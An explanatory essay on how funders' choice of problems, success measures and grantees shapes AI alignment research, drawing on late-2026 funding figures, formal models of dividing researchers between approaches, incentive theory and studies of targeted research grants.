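# How funders' choice of problems and success measures steers alignment research

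## Who funds alignment research, and what a funder decides

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including methods for checking that they do. This is difficult because developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They adjust billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs score well on some signal, such as the ratings of human graders. A model can learn to earn good ratings without learning what the graders wanted, and the difference may appear only later, in a situation nobody tested. Some researchers therefore try to improve the training signal, and some build tests to catch misbehaviour. Others work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, or on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, which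 does not depend on present AI systems. Researchers disagree about which of these approaches will prove most important, so it matters a good deal which ones funders support.

Funding for alignment research comes from governments, a small group of philanthropic funders, and AI companies, which employ their own alignment researchers. These funders may change what researchers work on, or they may mostly pay for what researchers would have done anyway. Nearly all the causal evidence on that question comes from biomedicine, energy and general science. The evidence for alignment is mostly descriptive: grant lists, funders' own documents and the testimony of people in the field.

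### Three decisions

A funder can steer research by defining the problem and what work counts as addressing it (problem framing), choosing how to judge progress (the success measure), and choosing who receives the money (performer selection). For example, suppose a foundation sets aside $30 million over three years for research on AI models that deceive their users, and publishes a call for proposals (a public invitation to apply).

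The foundation first has to define deception. If it means a mismatch between a model's answer and what the model's internal activity indicates is true, interpretability groups are obvious candidates for funding. If it means false statements that mislead people in practice, the natural applicants are researchers who run behavioural experiments. A philosopher who thinks nobody can study deception properly without a theory of what it is for a machine to believe something may not qualify under either definition.

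The foundation then chooses how to measure success. It might commission a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. The benchmark could use 2,000 recorded conversations, half of them containing a lie, and score each team on the share of lies it detects. The foundation might also set a milestone, a result promised by a set date, and renew funding only for teams that detect 90 per cent of the lies by month eighteen. A team interested in deception that unfolds over weeks of autonomous work would then have little reason to study it, because none of the conversations lasts that long.

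Finally, the programme manager chooses the grantees, which affects what research a call for proposals produces. With $30 million, the manager could give three laboratories $10 million each or a hundred individuals $300,000 each. The laboratories could afford to train and probe large models, while the individuals would mostly work on small ones or on theory.

A funder can be permissive in one decision and strict in another. For example, a broadly worded call for proposals is in effect narrow if it comes with a narrow benchmark. Funding is usually divided into targeted funding, where the funder chooses the topic, and response-mode funding, where the applicant does. This division isn't sharp, because a foundation that leaves the topic open still steers research when it decides which applicants' topics to fund.

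Much of this steering in AI safety happens outside published calls for proposals. Grantmakers look for people at conferences, think up organisations they would like to exist and recruit founders for them, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that gets most of its money from the field's largest funder. They may pay for only part of a group's work, promise more money if it reaches certain milestones, or back the team but for a different project. They rely mainly on rules of thumb, gut feeling and conversations with peers, and calculate less than grantmakers in some other areas. 80,000 Hours also warns them to be careful with casual suggestions, because applicants may treat these as conditions of funding.

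### Four ways a field can shift

Suppose that when the hypothetical programme ends, researchers are publishing three times as many papers on deception as before. The increase could have happened in four ways, each benefiting the field differently.

Established researchers may have changed topic. They give up time, skill and output by moving, and their old topics lose them. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, is trying to prompt similar moves. It has approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, establish an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, according to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

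Newcomers may have entered instead. They have less to give up, and when they enter, existing topics lose no current researchers, though they may gain fewer new ones. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, almost all of them that year. The grants went mainly to new projects and individuals in AI safety and biosecurity. These figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a grant platform that is itself a small funder.

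Perhaps it is also the case that nobody changed their mind, and the groups already working on deception survived and grew while others closed. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, discussed Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and said that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This is a funder's view of its own importance, but Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million in a single grant the previous November. Small early grants can matter too. The research group Timaeus began with $143,000 in August 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, and later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund chose this example as a success while it was raising money,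 and nobody has published a matching list of groups that closed because they didn't get a first grant.

The last possibility is relabelling. A group that has long studied whether models state their confidence accurately might rewrite its abstracts around deception and continue the same work. A count of papers or grants by keyword would show this as growth in deception research. To distinguish relabelling from the other three possibilities, an analyst has to follow authors and groups over time and examine the research in their papers, not just the titles.

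### Metric lock-in and crowding out

Metric lock-in is a field's continued use of a success measure after its members know of reasons to doubt it, because careers, tools and comparisons depend on it. Suppose that in the second year of the deception programme, somebody shows that the best detectors respond to odd phrasing in the recorded conversations and would miss a fluent lie. The field is locked in if teams keep the benchmark because doctoral students have half-finished theses scored on it, the shared software assumes its format, and reviewers want scores they can compare with fifty earlier ones. Keeping it because every alternative is worse would be a defensible choice, not lock-in. To establish lock-in, one has to show that a widely used benchmark is flawed, that people knew of the flaw, and why they kept using the benchmark.

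Crowding out happens when one line of work loses money, people or attention because a funder supports another. The simplest case is losing money, as when the foundation closes its small agent-foundations programme to pay for the deception programme, or other donors follow it and move their grants too. An agent-foundations group may also keep its full grant but fail to hire, because the candidates have taken better-paid jobs studying deception. Loss of attention is harder to measure. It happens when readers, reviewers and prospective students come to see deception as the problem that matters now and stop following other work.

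A topic's falling share of funding does not by itself show crowding out. If a field's total funding triples, a topic whose share halves still receives 50% more money than before. A topic may also shrink because its own researchers have lost faith in it, rather than because a funder displaced it.

### The funders in late 2026

Funding has more than tripled, if Manifund's figures are roughly right, though many are best guesses. The figures overstate the money for alignment research because they cover all AI safety work, including policy, security and training.

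| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409m | over $1bn | Public grant lists; own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | none recorded for AI safety | $250m | Estimate by Manifund |
| Longview Philanthropy | about $60m | $200m | Estimate from a staff member's forum post; target in hiring material since withdrawn |
| Macroscopic | about $30m | up to $100m | Estimate from a forum page; own plan, which includes other causes |
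| Astralis Foundation | no annual figure | about $100m | Own job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Own totals, all causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Own announcement; estimate |
| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | – | over £27m in all | Pooled fund with private backers; not an annual sum |
| AI Forge (US agencies DARPA and NSF) | – | about $1.5m per award | Open call to US universities |

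Estimates of Coefficient Giving's funding for 2025 depend on what is counted. Manifund added up two of Coefficient's public grant lists and got $409 million, while 80,000 Hours cites a figure of over $400 million that Coefficient shared privately. Coefficient itself reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, up from $168 million in 2024. Funding has grown on any of these counts. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025 on the same definition. In 2017, all donors together gave the field about $9 million, according to 80,000 Hours.

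Coefficient accounts for more than half of the funding from the thirteen philanthropic funders that Manifund lists. Its share is 72 per cent of about $566 million in the 2025 figures and 54 per cent of about $1.85 billion in the 2026 figures. Both totals count some money twice because several of these funders give to one another, and the 2025 total includes no figure for Astralis.

The fall in Coefficient's share probably overstates how much the sources of funding have diversified. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, alongside the fund's founding donor, Jaan Tallinn. That fund also supports other causes; *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a forum count based on recipients' websites, put AI's share at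 86 per cent. However, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* records over $200 million, across all causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Recipients also often draw on the same few funders. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's main supporters.

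Few people make these decisions. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI-focused teams, or more than $20 million per person for 2026, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. None of the five largest funders takes general applications, though Coefficient runs open calls for training programmes and events and invites founders to propose new organisations. So for most of the money, funders start choosing who will do the work before anybody applies.

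Critics see alignment research as concentrated in both its funding and its ideas, though the first need not imply the second. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a small circle around two early institutes and describe its close ties to major donors. They cite other scholars' charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and attribute the charge partly to the circle's shared culture.

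### Money and direction from AI companies

The next large donors may be the AI companies' own staff and foundations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with roughly another $53 billion in shares, at $95 a share. The seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their holdings, but those pledges are revocable and not legally binding, according to Anthropic's filing. Little of this money can reach researchers yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, as Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Pollard adds that charities from global health to animal welfare also hope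 to receive some of it, and expects Coefficient to be a main channel for the donations. If that happens, the field will have more donors, but the same grantmakers will choose which proposals to fund.

The OpenAI Foundation is richer still. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million that year. It has since approved $1 billion in commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on its tax filing. Those sums cover all causes. The foundation describes its "AI resilience" programme as supporting "practical technical solutions for maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks", which is broad enough to include biosecurity and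 cybersecurity. As of 1 November it had not published a list of the programme's grantees, so alignment's share is unknown.

TNW, a technology news site, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Some funders have tried to limit this dependence. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it donates its equity to a malaria charity by default.

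Grants are only part of what companies contribute to alignment research. Companies also employ alignment researchers, decide which problems they work on, and control access to the strongest models. None of this appears in grant data. Manifund compiles its database, Trace, from funders' published lists, tax filings and recipients' disclosures, none of which include companies' research budgets. An alignment topic that appears underfunded in such a database may be well staffed inside a company, and philanthropists' spending on a topic they favour may be small compared with what companies spend on it.

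Companies also direct outside researchers without making grants. In November 2026 OpenAI began bringing four outside organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, onto its premises to assess its models' alignment and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for the scope of the work, the secure environment in which assessors do it, and publication. Some company money does go into grants. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the UK's Alignment Project, though nobody has published how much each put in.

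## Models of how funding narrows or diversifies research

A funder that can support a hundred researchers and sees two rival approaches to a problem has to decide how many people to put on each. Philosophers have studied this decision with mathematical models, and economists have modelled the related decision of how to reward people whose work is hard to observe. These models can show which assumptions favour backing a single approach and which favour spreading the money. Finding out whether the assumptions hold in alignment, or in any other field, takes data.

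### Dividing researchers between two approaches

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at the structure by building physical models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist chooses it. Each choice is sensible on its own, but if crystallography fails on this molecule, nobody will have tried building models.

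To find a better division of people among approaches, Kitcher gives each approach a return function, which is the probability that the approach solves the problem if n people work on it. This probability is zero when nobody works on the approach, rises with each person added, and levels off at some ceiling, because an approach may be wrong no matter how many people work on it. The best division maximizes the chance that somebody solves the problem.

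Suppose 100 researchers can be divided between two approaches. With n researchers, approach A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n+20) and approach B with probability 0.3n/(n+10), independently of each other. A is more likely to succeed than B with the same number of researchers, and the upper limit on its chance of success is twice as high. If all 100 work on A, the chance of success is 60/120, or 0.50. If 70 work on A and 30 on B, A succeeds with probability 42/90 (0.467) and B with probability 9/40 (0.225). Both fail with probability 0.533 × 0.775 = 0.413, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.59.

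Splitting the researchers between A and B gives a better chance of success because of diminishing returns. The last 30 researchers on A raise its chance of success by only 3.3 percentage points, whereas on B the same people have a 22.5 per cent chance of solving the problem by another route. The best split is 72 to 28, but a funder who chose any split from 60/40 to 85/15 would lose no more than one percentage point in the overall chance of success.

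Kitcher uses a slightly different curve, p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the approach's ceiling and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. With N researchers in all, dividing them is best whenever

ln p_A − ln p_B < kN.

So dividing researchers between the approaches makes sense if the field is large, if the approaches respond quickly to effort, or if their ceilings are close. With ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 and k at 0.05, dividing them makes sense once the field has more than about 14 people.

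Researchers may divide themselves well between approaches without a planner. Kitcher supposes that they care only about winning a prize, and that everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. A crowded approach is then less attractive, because more people share the chance of winning. In the example, prize-seekers settle at 71 on A and 29 on B, one person away from the best split, if each approach is equally likely to succeed first when both succeed. A funder can undo this division if it pays only for A because A is more promising, since the people who would have chosen B to escape the competition can no longer afford to.

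The planner in Kitcher's paper is a "philosopher-monarch" who knows how promising each approach is and controls the whole workforce. No real funder knows an approach's return function, which is how its chance of success depends on the number of people working on it. A funder might estimate this for a method that chemists have used on hundreds of similar molecules, but would have little evidence for an approach with no record of solved problems. Kitcher also holds the number of researchers fixed and mostly ignores retraining, so his model doesn't show how much research a field would lose while people switched approaches.

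### When concentration wins

Now suppose that A has no chance of success with fewer than 80 researchers, perhaps because it requires a large shared facility. The table gives the chance that at least one approach succeeds, and its last column adds a minimum of 30 researchers for B.

| Researchers on A / B | No minimum | A needs 80 | A needs 80, B needs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
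| 80 / 20 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.587 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |

The 70/30 split was close to ideal before but is now the worst in the table, because the 70 people working on A achieve nothing. A minimum for A doesn't by itself justify putting everyone on A, since 80/20 still does better. Putting everyone on A is best only if the people left over after A's minimum is met are too few to make B work.

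A minimum size also makes mistakes more harmful. Moving one person from A to B at the 80/20 split cuts the chance of success from 0.584 to 0.203, so a funder that is unsure where the minimum lies has reason to overshoot it. The case for concentration also doesn't always favor the most promising approach. In a field of only 60 people, A's minimum is out of reach, so everybody should work on B, although A is more promising.

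Kitcher reaches similar conclusions with an S-shaped curve, on which the first few researchers achieve little, the next ones a great deal, and the last ones little again. If the entire workforce is too small to bring an approach up to its ceiling, everyone should join the more promising one. The same curve can also keep a field on the worse approach. One person who leaves A for B achieves almost nothing there, so nobody leaves, even if thirty people leaving together would help everyone. Kitcher's remedy is the laboratory director, who can move a whole group to another approach.

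A funder could do the same by paying a group to start together. In the hypothetical deception programme, this would favour three large grants over a hundred small ones, provided the work has a minimum size. That assumption is more plausible for experiments on large models than for theory.

Concentration can be the better choice even without any minimum if the approaches are likely to fail together. Suppose B can succeed only in cases where A succeeds too. The 70/30 split then has a 0.467 chance of success, worse than putting everyone on A. To simplify the algebra, Kitcher makes the opposite assumption, that the two approaches can't both succeed, which gives the same split a 0.692 chance. So the value of diversity depends heavily on whether the approaches would fail for different reasons. For example, two interpretability methods will fail together if both rest on the same mistaken assumption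 about how models store information, so funding both may add less diversity than it appears to.

### Keeping an unpopular approach alive for long enough

In these examples the planner knows each approach's prospects from the start. Researchers usually learn them by trying the approaches, so early results can end a line of work too soon. Doctors in the early twentieth century had two explanations for stomach ulcers, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer reported that biopsies from over 1,000 patients showed no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the explanation around 1980 and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

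Philosophers have simulated mistakes of this kind. Each simulated researcher begins with a random opinion of two methods and uses whichever looks better. After each round of a thousand attempts, the researcher updates on their own results and those of any colleagues whose work they can see. One method succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. Groups in which each researcher saw the results of only two colleagues settled on the better method more often than groups in which everyone saw everyone's results. When everyone saw the same results, they could all abandon the better method at once after a run of bad luck, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

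Stubbornness had a similar benefit. When researchers started with very firm opinions, the ranking reversed and fully connected groups did best, because it took a lot of shared evidence to change anyone's mind. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. A field therefore needs to stay diverse long enough to test its options and then converge. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this argument beyond science and attributes the success of many different ways of organising teams to temporary diversity.

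These simulations contain no funder, but a funder could have similar effects. Moving all its money after each striking result would have the same effect as full communication in the simulation. If it committed to a minority approach for, say, five years before reviewing it, it would add temporary stubbornness. The simulations can't show whether five years is right. The advantage of limited communication also depends on the simulation's settings, including how close the two methods are, and researchers can seldom tell which settings describe their field. The benefit of temporary diversity holds up better when modellers change the settings.

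### A central funder with limited vision

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* includes the funder in the simulation. Each square on a map represents a possible project, with similar projects close together. A square's height represents the project's significance, meaning how much its results would contribute to knowledge and eventually to human wellbeing. The simulation starts by placing hills, and then scientists, at random on the map.

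A grant lasts between two and seven years. When it ends, the scientist adds the height of their square to the field's total, moves to the highest neighbouring square, and applies again alongside newcomers. On average, about one in five applicants gets a grant. The simulation runs for 50 years.

The map changes as scientists work. A completed project loses all its remaining significance, because repeating a discovery adds little. In some runs, a major discovery also makes similar projects less significant and creates a new group of significant projects elsewhere on the map.

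Avin compares several ways of choosing grantees. An all-knowing funder picks the applicants on the highest squares. Peer reviewers do the same, but can judge only projects within two squares of something scientists have already worked on. A lottery picks at random. The most conservative funder keeps renewing its existing grantees and admits nobody new. Avin later adds a mixed rule, which gives half the money by peer review and half by lottery among projects too unfamiliar for reviewers to judge.

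On maps of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery accumulated far more significance than peer review did. On large maps where discoveries changed the value of other projects, both the lottery and the mixed rule did about as well as the all-knowing funder, which knew each project's current value but not how later discoveries would change it. Peer review kept funding projects on known hills, where scientists had already finished the best ones. It also renewed more grants, which a real funder might take for a sign of success.

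The result depends on how far reviewers can see. Avin justifies the short range by citing Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers' scores fall steeply when more than 70 per cent of a proposal's key terms are new to the literature. When Avin let reviewers see further, peer review did as well as the lottery, but the mixed rule did better than peer review even at a range of four or five squares.

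Several of the model's assumptions favour the lottery. All scientists are equally skilled, experience gives no advantage, and every funded project succeeds, so reviewers have no incompetent applicants to screen out. Newcomers arrive at random points on the map, which gives the lottery its variety. If applicants instead crowded around the topics they expected funders to like, a lottery would mostly choose among similar projects. Avin acknowledges that random placement is unrealistic and warns against basing policy on a single idealised model. *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) nevertheless counts three funding streams that already use some random selection.

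Avin's simulation also does not model targeted funding, because its funder waits for proposals and never names a topic. A call for proposals would exclude most topics before anyone applied. That could be an improvement if the funder knew which topics were most valuable, but the simulation cannot show whether it does. The simulation also adds up many separate contributions, while Kitcher asks whether anybody solves one problem. A lottery that produces a lot of useful work might still be a poor way to assemble the 80 people a single approach needs.

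Funders can narrow a field even if every researcher keeps working as before. Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a research community without corrupting anyone in it. Researchers already use different methods, and a company can support those whose methods tend to favour its product. These researchers then publish more, and a system that rewards productivity advances their careers. Holman and Bruner add that independent funding can make the bias worse if it comes without further restrictions.

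### Rewarding measured work

The models so far concern which approach researchers work on. A funder's measures also influence how researchers spend their time once they have a grant. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

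Let m be the hours a researcher spends on work that the funder measures, and u the hours on work that it doesn't. The funder pays a reward a for each measured hour. The researcher chooses m and u to make

a·m − C(m, u)

as large as possible, where C is the personal cost of the work, such as fatigue. Researchers enjoy some of their work and will do a certain amount without any reward, so suppose that they start out doing both kinds. At the best choice, an extra hour of either kind brings no net gain:

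C_m = a and C_u = 0.

Here C_m and C_u are the costs of one more hour of each kind. If the funder raises a, the researcher increases m. The unmeasured work still earns nothing, so the second condition must continue to hold as m and u change:

C_um·dm + C_uu·du = 0, and therefore du/dm = −C_um / C_uu.

C_uu is positive because each further hour of the same work is more tiring than the last. C_um is positive if the two kinds of work compete, so that an hour on one makes an hour on the other harder. In that case, u falls whenever m rises. If the ratio C_um/C_uu is one half, for example, each extra measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. If an unmeasured hour is also worth twice as much to the funder as a measured one, the loss cancels the gain and the best reward is zero.

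The effect is stronger when the burden on the researcher depends only on the total number of hours worked. Moving an hour from unmeasured to measured work then increases the reward without adding to the burden, so any positive reward moves all the effort to the measured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured work is essential, the best contract in this case is a fixed wage, even if the measure is perfectly accurate about the part it covers.

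In the deception programme, the measured work is raising the detection rate on the recorded conversations. The unmeasured work might be checking whether the detector would catch a liar in other settings. If renewal depends on the detection rate, a team has a reason to postpone that check, even if every member thinks it is important. A more precise score on the same conversations wouldn't remove that reason.

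One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies is to put the measured tasks in one job and the unmeasured tasks in another. A funder could reward one team for its benchmark score and give a second team a fixed grant to look for ways the benchmark misleads. This assumes the funder knows what its measure leaves out and how much that is worth, but in a new field it may know neither.

The result also reverses if each kind of work makes the other easier. If building a detector makes it easier to study where detectors fail, C_um is negative, and rewarding the measured work also increases the unmeasured work. Mathematics alone can't show which case applies in a particular field. The model also doesn't show that metric lock-in will follow, because it describes only one funder and one contract.

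### Paying people to explore

Even a complete and accurate measure can discourage new approaches if the reward comes too early. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, over two periods, can choose an established method, an untested one, or not trying at all. The employer sees whether the worker succeeds but not which option the worker chose.

Suppose each period is a year, and the established method succeeds half the time. The new method has a 40 per cent chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 10 per cent of the time. Its chance of success in the first year is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42 per cent, which is worse than the established method. But a success would raise its estimated chance of success in the second year to 79 per cent, and after a failure the researcher can go back to the established method. Trying the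 new method first gives 1.04 successes over two years on average, against 1.00 for using the established method throughout.

If the funder pays for success in the first year, the researcher should choose the old method, which has a 50 per cent chance of success, compared with 42 per cent for the new one. If the funder pays only for two successes in a row, the new method is better, with a 33 per cent chance compared with 25 per cent for the old one. So a contract that encourages exploration pays nothing for an early success alone. It does pay for a late success that follows an early failure, so a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

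Manso's best contract sometimes rewards early failure itself. This can happen when the new method is so risky that failing in the first year is better evidence of exploration than succeeding twice. The contract must still reward long-term success, because otherwise the researcher could collect the payment for failure by doing nothing.

The funder has to promise these terms in advance. If it decides each year's payment separately, it can't make the first year's reward depend on what happens in the second. Manso shows that a series of short contracts costs more than one long contract, and that if the new method is burdensome enough for the worker, no series of short contracts will get the worker to explore.

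However, funders can tolerate failure without continuing every grant. The threat of ending a grant after a failure pushes researchers towards the safe method, but it also discourages them from doing nothing. The threat can therefore help exploration if researchers are more tempted to do nothing, but harm it if they are more tempted to use the safe method.

Manso assumes that the funder knows the odds for both methods and can recognise success. The problem arises only because the funder can't see which method the researcher uses. Research funders can read proposals, so they may be able to solve part of the problem by paying directly for the untested method. But they can't easily stop a grantee from drifting back to safer work, and the timing of rewards would matter there.

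Some experimental evidence supports this idea. *Is Pay-for-Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2011) tested payment schemes in a laboratory. People whose scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy, than people on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay. Manso, Pierre Azoulay and Joshua Graff Zivin also tested the idea on scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

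The laboratory result gives some reason to doubt that a fixed wage, which Holmstrom and Milgrom propose when only part of the work can be measured, is enough to make people explore. But the experimenters could measure performance at the end of the session. An alignment funder may have to decide whether to renew funding before anyone knows if a method works on the more capable models it was developed for, and neither patience nor a longer contract will make that information available in time.

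## Do researchers follow calls for proposals?

A call for proposals changes a field only if it leads some people to do different research. Kitcher's planner could move chemists between approaches at will, but a real funder has to attract researchers, who may decide the new topic isn't worth the trouble or apply with work they were going to do anyway.

Five recent studies, none of them about alignment, measure how far targeted funding shifts what researchers study. They cover grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a Swedish foundation, British funders, US energy programmes, and the national funders of Norway and Switzerland. Their results seem to conflict. In some, researchers with targeted funding move towards the funder's topic. In others, they move no further than unsuccessful applicants, or than researchers whose grants let them choose their own topic. Much of the conflict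 comes from differences in whom the studies compare and what they count as a change.

### The price of a new topic

The NIH mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves. It also issues calls that set aside money, usually $2–3 million, for a narrow topic such as brain tumours in children. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these calls to estimate switching costs, meaning what a researcher gives up by changing topic.

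Nobody can observe switching costs directly, so Myers inferred them from which calls scientists applied to. Suppose a scientist is equally likely to apply to a $2 million call close to their past work and to a $3 million call further away. The extra $1 million then makes up for the extra distance. Myers estimated this trade-off from about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. Myers also accounted for competition, because more money attracts more rivals, and ignoring them would make scientists look less interested in money than they are.

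Closeness to past work mattered far more than money in researchers' responses to calls. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile did. In the lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers estimates that a 10 per cent increase in expected funding induces a change of topic of about 1 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.1. At that rate, a 30 per cent change takes four times the money, a sum that Myers puts at roughly $4 million in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019).

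That sum is an expected amount, the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a scientist with an even chance would have to be competing for $8 million. The NIH offers far less. In one sample in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, applicants to the calls requested $1.9 million on average and 47 per cent of them won, so they could expect about $0.9 million.

These changes are also smaller than they sound. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, and a typical one would be a DNA vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. Most outsiders would see these as the same line of work, but on Myers's estimates, the virologist would want about four times the expected funding to choose the DNA vaccine over the dengue trial.

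Several things could make it hard for researchers to switch topics. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, specialised knowledge takes years to build up, and scientists like some kinds of work more than others. Switching may also harm a career. In *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, Alnor (2026) analysed nearly a million biomedical papers and found that a paper was more likely to be highly cited if its team had done more work on the topic before. This is a correlation, and the earlier research Alnor reviews is mixed. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who switch topics receive fewer citations, whereas Yu and colleagues found that physicists who changed direction more between their early and late careers gained more.

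The $4 million figure may include more than the cost of switching topics. NIH staff told Myers that they write calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. If scientists had avoided those areas because the problems looked intractable, some of the money would compensate them for taking on such problems. The figure is also an average over scientists, most of whom never apply, and a funder only needs to find enough people who would switch for less. Myers also found that the calls attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the calls' extra cost.

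### Putting a number on similarity

To say whether a researcher has moved at all, let alone by 30 per cent, an analyst needs a measure of how close two pieces of research are. A common method compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. Suppose a foundation publishes the call on deceptive AI models from the earlier example, and a researcher who works on calibration (whether models state their confidence accurately) writes one abstract before the call and one after. The analyst uses a collection of 1,000 papers to determine which words are rare.

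| Word | Papers that contain it | Weight per use | Uses in the call | Uses in the earlier abstract | Uses in the later abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| model | 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| deception | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| probe | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| calibration | 100 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each word's weight here is log₁₀(1,000/n), where n is the number of papers that contain the word. "Model" appears in all 1,000 papers, so its weight is zero. Multiplying the number of times a text uses each word by that word's weight gives the text's scores for the other three words: (4, 1, 0) for the call, (0, 1, 3) for the earlier abstract and (2, 2, 1) for the later one.

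To compare two lists, the analyst multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the length of each list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the call and the earlier abstract this gives

(4×0 + 1×1 + 0×3) / (√17 × √10) = 0.08,

and for the call and the later abstract

(4×2 + 1×2 + 0×1) / (√17 × √9) = 0.81.

A score of 0 means the texts share no weighted words, and 1 means they use the same weighted words in the same proportions. By this measure, the researcher's work has become much more similar to the call.

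Real studies refine the method. Myers used an algorithm from the US National Library of Medicine in which, other things being equal, a shared topic that is ten times rarer adds ten times as much to the score. The Swedish study grouped words that tend to occur together into 200 topics, so a paper about lying can still score as similar to a call about deception even if it never uses the word "deception".

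None of this shows whether the research itself has changed. The calibration researcher might have relabelled the same experiments. Two of the five studies partly avoid this problem by sorting papers into topics according to which papers cite each other. Rewriting an abstract doesn't change a paper's citations, although a researcher can change those too. Sorting papers this way also misses any move within a single topic.

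### The applicants who got nothing

The cleanest way to measure a grant's effect is to compare winners with similar applicants who lost. Myers could do this at the NIH because panels organised by scientific field score the proposals, which then compete for budgets organised by disease. Two proposals of equal quality can therefore have different chances of winning because one institute has less money that year. Myers used these differences to study 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 ordinary ones. Winners of targeted grants published more than the losers did, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call.

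*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) found no such gap in Sweden. It studied calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which funds natural science, engineering and medicine. An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023), gives the details. Between 2011 and 2018 the foundation ran 21 calls on topics from energy materials to cybersecurity, and funded 152 of the 1,234 applications it received. Mancuso and Broström compared the applicants with scientists in Sweden who published in the same fields but didn't apply, matching the two groups on seniority, publication record, and how close their work had been to the call in each of the previous five years.

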